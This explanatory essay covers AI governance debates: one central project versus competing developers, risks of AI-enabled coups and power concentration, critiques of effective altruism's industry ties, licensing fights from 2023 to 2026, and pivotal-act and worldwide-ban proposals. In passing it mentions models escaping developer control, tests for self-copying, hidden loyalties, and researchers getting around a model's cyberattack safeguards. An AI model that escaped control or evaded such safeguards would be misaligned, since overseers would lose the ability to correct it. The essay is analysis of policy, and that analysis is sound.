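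A single project would deliberately create exclusive access and leave no rival with comparable systems to help look for hidden loyalties. MAGIC's isolated machines and prison terms for leaks would make theft harder, but they could also stop a scientist from warning the outside world that the project's leaders were misusing it. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical means of enforcing them, and giving several actors the power to prevent a coup.

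*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a Forethought essay from November by an analyst writing as nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its makers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The ranges around the essay's estimates are wide, and nonplus says the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

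Heads of government figure in more than half of nonplus's total. Nonplus thinks the two most likely routes are a dictatorship pulling ahead of the democratic countries in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A national project would weaken this check by putting the government and the developer on the same side.

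But if the greatest danger is that a dictatorship gets ahead, splitting the democracies' talent among rival companies might increase that danger, and a slowdown by the democracies alone almost certainly would. The same estimates can therefore support a well-guarded project that several democracies run together.

Concentrated power could be a loss even if the people who held it were decent. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that fewer rulers probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future. People with different values can engage in moral trade, each giving way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. Forethought acknowledges that moral diversity also has downsides. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the podcast host Qureshi in December 2025 that power could also shift gradually to a small elite without a coup.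 She would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that each could check the others.

The reply is based on the danger of competition, which led Scher and colleagues to call for worldwide coordination. When there are many developers, all of them have to avoid losing control of their AI. Spreading AI more widely protects people from a tyrant only if somebody can control the AI. If nobody can control superintelligence, each additional project increases the risk without adding any protection.

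A rough calculation shows how people who agree about both dangers can reach opposite conclusions. Let *m* be the chance that humans lose control of AI, and *c* the chance that a tiny group seizes power if they do not. The chance that one or the other happens is:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

This example uses nonplus's 23% as the value of *c* when developers compete. The other numbers are invented. In the example, a single project would halve the chance of losing control but raise the chance of a seizure of power to 35%.

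| Chance of losing control if developers compete | Total risk with competing developers | Total risk with a single project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 37% |
| 25% | 42% | 43% |
| 50% | 62% | 51% |

With these numbers, the single project is safer if the chance of losing control exceeds about 27%. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who puts that chance at 5% or 10%, should prefer competition. People at MIRI, who think disaster is close to certain if superintelligence comes soon, should prefer almost any arrangement that prevents it. Neither side needs to suspect the other's motives to explain the disagreement. The result would change if a single project made a seizure of power less likely, as a truly international one might, or if human extinction were considered much worse than rule by a few people.

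There are also options besides having one AI project or several. An authority can have the power to stop others from building AI without having the power to build it itself. Yonathan Arbel, who writes for the magazine AI Frontiers, opposes nationalising AI because he thinks it would do more harm than good. He would give the government narrower powers instead, such as taxation and the right to order a pause. Some people who fear concentrated power favour a ban on superintelligence because nobody can use a system to seize power if it hasn't been built. Others answer that weaker AI might be enough for a takeover, in which case the ban would have to start much earlier and cover much more.

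### The charge against effective altruism

Forethought's objections would hold even if everyone who proposed a central project were completely honest. In November 2026, effective altruism drew a different kind of criticism, aimed at people and their connections. The movement tries to use money and careers to do the most good possible, and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement is now too entangled with AI companies to restrain them, and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

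Other critics focus on money. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres describes Anthropic as basically an effective-altruist organisation and expects its sale of shares to bring the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claims that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, researchers who look independent could rely on the same few donors, who might own shares in the companies the researchers want to restrain.

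Williams thinks the movement does too little to restrain the industry. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration criticizes it from the opposite side, accusing it of promoting AI "doom". The two complaints partly conflict, because a movement that existed to serve AI companies would be unlikely to warn that their products might end the world unless the warnings helped those companies. Critics who suspect regulatory capture believe that the warnings do help them.

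Abi Olvera defends effective altruism in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), written some weeks before Williams's essay. She argues that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. She points to its other work, such as malaria charities and campaigns for more housing. GiveWell, which recommends charities, estimates that it has helped to save about 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole movement is a front for the AI industry, but such work doesn't remove a conflict of interest over Anthropic.

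A better answer to Williams is that somebody whose wealth or funding depends on a leading AI company has reason to favour rules the company could operate under, such as licences that rivals would struggle to obtain. They also have reason to oppose a worldwide ban, which would destroy much of the company's value. Williams's charge therefore justifies extra scrutiny of licensing and pacing plans from people with such ties, but gives much less reason to doubt somebody who asks for a ban. The charge also doesn't show that the arguments for any of these proposals are wrong, and people with no stake can check them.

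Part of the charge is still valid, because a conflict of interest can keep people from making certain proposals, and checking the published ones won't reveal that. Judges step aside from cases involving companies they own shares in, even if nobody has shown that they are corrupt. Safety researchers could at least disclose who funds them and what they own.

### Motives or merits

Some of the sharpest criticism of the companies concerns what they have done. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) advises readers to ignore everything AI companies say about risk. It argues that company heads signed a statement on the danger of extinction in 2023 and then sped up, and that they kept releasing stronger models even after endorsing pacing. If this account is right, it is a good reason to doubt the executives' promises, but it does not show that pacing is a bad idea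 and might even strengthen the case for making it compulsory. The criticism also does not apply in the same way to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since most of them do not decide when their companies release a model.

The specialists who have studied concentrated power most closely object mainly to the proposals themselves. They ask who would control a central project, who could stop that person, and what would happen if a worse person took over. The attacks on researchers' motives and conduct come mostly from individual commentators, and we can't tell from their essays how common their view is among researchers. On this evidence, a safety researcher who proposes a single project can expect opposition from experts, much of it from colleagues who share the fear of AI and don't question the researcher's honesty.

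It is not known whether those colleagues would also trust the researcher less. Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in organisations, and Saeri and colleagues asked about risks and responsibility, but neither team asked experts to rate a person who had made a proposal. A future round of the AI Impacts survey could easily do this. It could describe the same safety researcher to every respondent, randomly vary whether that researcher recommends a single international project or independent inspectors, and ask how far respondents would rely on the researcher's technical results.

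## Licensing and government approval of AI models, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but the debate over licensing is a rough substitute. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies and safety researchers asked American lawmakers for rules that varied widely in strictness. If strict demands are what make people suspicious, critics should have attacked the proposers' motives more over licensing than over milder rules.

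### The request for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee (official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do as "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw licences from developers who broke the rules. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's computers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected, and that existing models did not need it.

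In his slightly milder written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of ability. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government about a model, without waiting for permission.

Kennedy questioned Altman about self-interest. He asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job but could recommend other people. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. These answers addressed his personal gain but not what OpenAI might gain. A company head's offer to recommend regulators would also not have reassured someone worried about regulatory capture.

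The senators were mostly welcoming. Richard Durbin was struck that large companies were pleading for regulation, and the law firm Pillsbury reported that several senators, including Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, supported a federal agency. Altman did not visibly lose these senators' trust by asking for licences, although they could support an agency without trusting him. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce, to a new agency.

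### How a licence works, and whom it favours

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues described licensing as the strongest of several ways to enforce safety standards. In outline, the law sets a threshold, usually an amount of computation or a level of ability. A developer planning to cross it applies to the regulator with test results and a safety plan. The regulator, or an outside evaluator it approves, checks the evidence, then grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. After release, the developer reports incidents, and the regulator can withdraw the licence if the model proves more dangerous than expected.

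Large companies can more easily afford to apply for a licence. Suppose an application costs $30 million to prepare, whatever the applicant's size. That would be 0.3% of a large company's $10 billion annual AI budget, but 30% of a start-up's $100 million budget. Delay also hurts the start-up more, because the large company can keep selling its already licensed model while it waits. Exempting small developers solves the problem only until one of them wants to build a frontier model, which is when it would become a serious rival.

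### Objections to the policy, and attacks on its authors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The knowledge needed to train models was widespread and the cost was falling, so a regulator would have to police more and more people, and those who intended harm would not apply for a licence. Licensing would also leave the market to a few companies, and if thousands of products relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to protect the likely targets of attack, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

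Their first point is weaker against a licence that covers only the newest models, which remain extremely expensive to train. Such a licence could not permanently prevent an ability from spreading, but it might delay the spread long enough for others to prepare. The strength of the argument does not depend on Altman's sincerity.

In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories accepted that people could misuse openly available models, but argued that this was also true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny generally makes technology safer. They directed their objection at policy, warning that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

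Some of the signatories made stronger accusations elsewhere. That same week Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture AI regulation. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to get rules that would damage open-source competitors. LeCun accused academics of naivety more than dishonesty, telling Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to the lobbyists. We would expect this difference if people infer motives from what a speaker stands to gain.

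LeCun and Ng had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which let people download its models, a strategy that licensing could have ended. Ng invested in AI start-ups. To be consistent, anyone who dismisses Altman's case for licences because OpenAI might profit should also dismiss LeCun's case against them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about falling costs is more useful here, because others can check it without deciding whom to trust.

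*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) suggests that many critics were worried about the wrong kind of regulatory capture. Kevin Wei of the research organisation RAND and three colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy and how they did it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. LeCun and Ng, by contrast, had warned of strict rules that would shut out rivals.

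Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss, was the channel of influence mentioned most often, by 15 of the 17 experts. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. Wei and colleagues recommended building expertise in government and finding funding for AI research that does not depend on the industry. Their study records what a small, hand-picked group of experts believed, so it cannot show how often capture happens. But it gives a reason to be as suspicious of a company that proposes weak rules as of one that proposes strict ones.

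### California's two bills

California's legislature passed two frontier-model bills by State Senator Scott Wiener, one in 2024 and a milder one in 2025, but neither created a licence.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
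| Main duties | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
| Prominent supporters | Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm | Anthropic, the advocacy group Encode |
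| Prominent opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi | Technology trade associations |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |

SB 1047 would have required considerably more than the annual reports Nate Soares compared it to, but much less than Altman had requested in the Senate. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should set the rules. This opposition counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted strict regulation to keep rivals out, because the bill covered only very expensive models and so would have burdened OpenAI while doing little to hinder start-ups. It also gave sceptics another reason to question how serious Altman's request had been.

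In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic had asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei wrote in 2026 that he had mixed feelings about the bill because rules written so early could easily target the wrong things. He said that under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort.

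Some opponents of SB 1047 attacked its supporters' motives. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. In response, Hendrycks gave up his equity and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Such a financial sacrifice ought to restore trust, but it didn't persuade the bill's main opponents, whose opposition may never have been about his shares.

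### Whether a milder demand brought milder attacks

SB 53 met less resistance, and by 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to build on it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomes the California law and similar ones in New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. Making the demand milder evidently helped it win support.

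The attacks on motives continued. While Nathan Calvin of Encode was working on SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed him for material including his private messages about the bill. Calvin accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against the company.

Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI.

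Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would have preferred a federal standard. He also listed Trump administration policies that Anthropic had supported.

The exemption is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush small companies. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, discounts Amodei's views much less than Sacks did. He advises policymakers to consider them while remembering how much money Amodei has at stake.

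Amodei's reply also did not address the suspicion that Anthropic supported SB 53 out of self-interest. Anthropic says that it had followed many of the law's practices for years before they became compulsory, so the law required little change from it and may have required more from some of its rivals. A self-interested company in that position would have been as likely to support the law as a sincere one, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence of its motives either way.

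Comparing the two bills cannot isolate the effect of a milder demand. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, a new president had taken office, a group of experts Newsom had appointed had recommended transparency, and Congress had fought over whether to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic had become a much larger company and a more prominent supporter. It had also clashed with the administration over other matters, such as selling chips to China, so Sacks, himself a technology investor, had reasons to attack it that were unrelated to SB 53. The episode does show that a company can ask for little more than published safety plans and still face the accusation Altman faced for requesting licences.

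### The companies' plans of June 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress to go beyond transparency. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model.

Eight days later, Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block AI model releases, alongside Amodei's essay comparing AI regulation to aviation safety. The proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to hire an evaluator that has no financial interest in them and can publish criticisms freely. To stop developers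 from choosing lenient evaluators, the government might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Anthropic's plan would let a developer release a model unless the government intervened, and OpenAI's would let a developer do so even after a bad evaluation, so neither company proposed licensing in the strict sense.

Amodei says he wants more regulation than he did in 2025 because the risks have become clear enough to write rules for. He cites the cybersecurity dangers revealed by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. A sincere person might well ask for stricter rules as the evidence grew, but so might a company that had become large enough to afford them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* mentions Anthropic's planned share sale but mainly criticizes Amodei for wanting democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to autocracies.

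In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, observes that most of the early commentary on OpenAI's plan was about why the company had written it. Khan instead examines what it would take to make the plan work, and finds its central requirement much weaker than it looked. An evaluator who cannot withhold permission, Khan writes, "is not really a gate". The developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, which would be more likely when CAISI was busy.

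Khan also found two ways the plan could favour established companies. First, compulsory audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to enter the frontier market. OpenAI says it does not want to lock in the present industry, but it gives no threshold and does not say who would pay. Second, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies and rely on measurements they supplied, and whoever designs the test for a dangerous ability largely decides which models count as dangerous. Khan suggests that the government do the testing itself, which should be feasible with only about five frontier developers, and keep the final say over methods.

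This charge of regulatory capture is more precise than those made in 2023, and it does not require OpenAI to have bad intentions. Engineers who sincerely want good tests will still tend to propose tests that suit the systems they know. The charge also fits the fears of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, since a company that supplies the measurements can weaken a rule without opposing it.

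The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's plan far exceeded expectations. He worried that Congress would dilute it, that the government would enforce it selectively, and that states would give up their own laws in return for very little. The proposal somewhat improved his opinion of OpenAI, but he wanted to see how the company behaved. He said he would be content if OpenAI really adopted the position, and if the political groups it supported did too and gave up underhanded tactics.

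### When the government blocked a model

On 12 June, the administration blocked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by placing them under export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Two days earlier, Anthropic had asked for a lawful way to block dangerous models. The White House had just issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

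Kahn (2026) reports in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive called the White House. The government's order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the models, so the company switched both models off for everyone. More than 100 cybersecurity and policy experts signed a letter saying that defenders needed the models. Many experts also said that the workaround revealed nothing that people couldn't already get from other models, which the government had not restricted. Anthropic restored access about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

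People's reactions depended on what they already thought of Anthropic. Those who believed that it exaggerated danger to advertise its products were delighted, and said that it had brought the controls on itself. LeCun endorsed this view. People who thought the company sincere were divided, and some suspected that it had released Fable carelessly. The cost of the controls to Anthropic does not seem to have changed anyone's mind about its honesty, which is reasonable, since the company had not chosen to bear that cost.

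Some people found it ironic that a company that wanted licensing complained about being regulated. Anthropic replied that it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kahn sympathises, and so, in effect, does the policy writer Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration. Ball complained that the government was now licensing AI under secret and constantly changing rules, which it applied more harshly to organisations it disliked. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, thought the order was at least plausibly lawful.

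Ball's objection concerns the authority's legitimacy. Officials who control a licensing agency might use it against their opponents, a problem for researchers who propose licensing that Altman's questioners hardly raised in 2023. Anthropic's framework addresses this by suggesting that an agency might have to treat similar models alike, act only on specified violations and go to court before imposing a penalty.

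### Losing trust by asking for too little

Four months later Anthropic angered safety advocates with a weaker proposal. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

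| | OpenAI's plan, June | Anthropic's plan, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | CAISI, with outside assessors it certifies | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, perhaps under licence | Evaluators who certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Could the government block a release? | No | Yes, with several options for how | Only by persuading a federal court that the model poses an imminent risk of specified kinds of catastrophe |
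| What would happen to state laws | Federal law would replace those on the same risks | Federal law would replace them only if it were at least as strong as the plan | Federal law would replace some laws on frontier models |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill defined a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause had to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim adds that the draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over SB 53, said that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry".

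Anthropic's June framework had included the court requirement as an option, so the company had not simply reversed itself. But in June it had also wanted strong checks on the evaluators, and had said that Congress should not override state laws unless it replaced them with a rigorous federal regime. The draft dropped many of those checks and still overrode some state laws.

Hashim thinks the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests won out over its concern for safety. He also offers a less damning explanation, that a company just punished by a capricious government will want to limit what governments can do. Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, says Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models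 blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, however, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

The reaction supports part of Soares's argument for candour. The company had warned of catastrophe but asked for a remedy its listeners thought far too small, so they concluded that something other than that fear was guiding it. The leak may have increased their distrust, because people learned of the draft from a newspaper after hearing the company's stronger public position. Companies often keep draft bills confidential, though, and the critics complained mostly about the contents of this one.

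The advocates who objected in October had different concerns from Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation. Hashim accused it of avoiding the regulation that would be needed if its fears were right. A company that moves from strict demands to mild ones may therefore change who distrusts it without becoming more trusted overall. No pollster measured either group's trust before and after such a change, and most of the people reporters quoted were already campaigning for or against regulation.

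On 30 November Amodei published another set of proposals for Congress. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". By then Amodei had also called on the leading companies to slow down together, so the reception may have had as much to do with that call as with his plans for testing and blocking models.

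## Pivotal acts and a worldwide ban on superintelligence

Critics of the companies' licensing plans could point to what each company stood to gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has no model to sell, but he made the field's most drastic proposals. He first developed the idea of a pivotal act, which would put one team in control of the technology, and later called for a worldwide ban, under which nobody would control it. Comparing reactions to the two proposals therefore gives some idea of how much suspicion comes from what a proposer might gain and how much from the use of force.

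### From a definition to burning chips

Yudkowsky's definition dates from 2015, but according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* the term began to spread only in 2020 and 2021. The concept started as a test of which research mattered. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Dealing 1% more slowly changes little, because an ace will still come up. A pivotal act stops the deal or makes a good ace far more likely. The strict definition was meant to stop researchers from presenting modest work, such as a paper on robotic cars and unemployment, as a contribution to saving the world.

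Arbital also asks which pivotal act would need the least dangerous AI. One candidate is a limited system that prevents all hostile superintelligences, preferably only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Arbital classes a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as only a borderline pivotal act.

The idea became notorious through Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that the world can't just decide not to build it, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a developer that builds only a weak, harmless system doesn't solve the problem. He concludes that while only one or a few developers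 have powerful AI, one of them must use it to stop the rest. His usual example is "burn all GPUs".

Yudkowsky says he would not actually want an AI to shut down every GPU, because microscopic machines would have to find every chip in a very complicated world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and calls it a mild overestimate. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would control a system that powerful. He thinks many clever-sounding methods would not, and that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to matter.

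Yudkowsky's reason for choosing the example is less reassuring. He writes that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people will discuss as serious policy, so he picked one he could truthfully deny advocating. This implies that the real candidates are too shocking to name. Leahy and Gabe's complaint about people who hide drastic beliefs applies here, although he at least tells readers he is holding something back.

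### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch had criticized the idea two months earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He had heard dozens of people argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first team to build a safe system lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first team should use its AI to destroy everybody else's hardware. Critch accepts the premises but not the conclusion, because the team does not have to do everything itself. Well before it has an AI that could destroy other projects' hardware, it will probably have other surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

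He also argues that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. A laboratory that means to shut down its rivals by force, perhaps by hacking or threatening them, has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to collaborate in good faith, so other institutions stop wanting to work with them. As the laboratory grows, its staff begin to suspect that colleagues with more conventional opinions might abandon the plan. Rivals learn from departing staff that the laboratory is willing to invade their property. They fear that a raid on their machines could go wrong and injure them, so they race to get powerful AI first and take more risks. If the laboratory wins anyway, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them, and may do something rash.

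In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch says that an executive should hesitate to employ people who are willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good, because they might slip out with a thumb drive and try to use the AI against their own employer.

In this account, rivals can fear the laboratory more if they believe it sincerely wants to save the world, because sincere people are more likely to go through with the plan. Its staff would not reassure these rivals by giving up shares or salary.

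Critch thinks humanity should have ways of forcibly disabling hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI has leaked onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

Critch's forecast is untested because, by his account, none of the leading companies had adopted the plan. It also applies less directly to a researcher who has no powerful AI and so cannot carry out a raid. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought laboratories should carry out the plan, and he warned that even jokes about melting chip factories could frighten people.

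### What the defenders replied

One reader told Critch that he had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. The reader argued that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which most institutions ignore the danger, so telling them to leave the job to the United Nations is no use if they can't persuade it to take the danger seriously. The reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by one party does harm, but they disagreed about whether evidence could persuade governments to act in time. The US government's block on two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that one government can act abruptly, but it was responding to a cybersecurity problem and didn't need any other country to agree.

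As an example of work that many institutions could share, Critch had suggested that states and companies build a network of devices that would emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky himself replied by asking who would control the network, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would involve against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are scary, and that a vague plan only sounds less scary. His reply is a good answer to Critch's example, because a country that refuses monitoring faces force whether one laboratory or forty states built the network. It does not answer Critch's worry about how rivals react to a single laboratory with its own plan.

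In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, another defender objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject, arguing that if one turns out to be necessary, people who have never dared to discuss it will attempt it hastily and badly. The defender also said that "safer" can mean doing less harm oneself or leaving the world in less danger. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but increased the harm from the disease. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may likewise be less dangerous itself while leaving the world in more danger. Rather than burning chips, the defender preferred the gentler act of running fast computer copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary.

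A sceptic in the same discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only 2% to 5%. A critic of the term compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station, which comes mostly from many layers of protection and rarely from one heroic intervention. If small measures add up to enough protection, no team needs to seize control and act for everyone, but if they don't, refusing to act may be fatal.

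Nate Soares (2022) wrote in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that people often asked him whether a small subset of humanity should have so much control over the future. He agreed that a small group should not decide how the future goes, and said he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration. Since none exists, he argued, whoever can prevent the catastrophe must do so and then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He expected people capable of solving alignment to be unusually willing to hand over power, and said that alignment researchers generally take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted.

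This defence requires outsiders to rely on the character of the people they are worried about. Soares offers no mechanism that would force the team to give up its power, and a team able to stop every other AI project could probably resist anyone who tried to force it. One critic replied that major states had reached arms-control agreements within a few years, so it was too early to call a negotiated solution infeasible.

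### The demand for a ban, and the passage on air strikes

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), published in TIME magazine on 29 March, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under this proposal, states would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

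The passage that drew the most attention dealt with countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if one of them was building a computing cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

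Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons, which he had not written. He had asked states to bomb data centres even if the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he later said that he still supported the taboo against using them first. Vice's main objection still holds, because an air strike on a data centre in China or the United States could easily start a war between them. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* mocked the article. At a White House briefing, a Fox News reporter asked about the warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, the press secretary and several others in the room chuckled.

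Effective altruists were divided over *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In one discussion, a participant thought its policy made a lot of sense as an enforceable treaty. Another replied that attacking countries that had never signed went considerably further than enforcing a treaty.

Yudkowsky replied to his critics on Twitter that all law rests on force and that he had said openly what a ban would require so that people could argue honestly about whether it was worth it. He conceded that treaties usually bind only those who sign them and that an alliance prepared to strike non-signatories would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor as a precedent. Such openness protects an author from the charge of hiding something, but it also gave hostile writers the most quotable sentence in the article.

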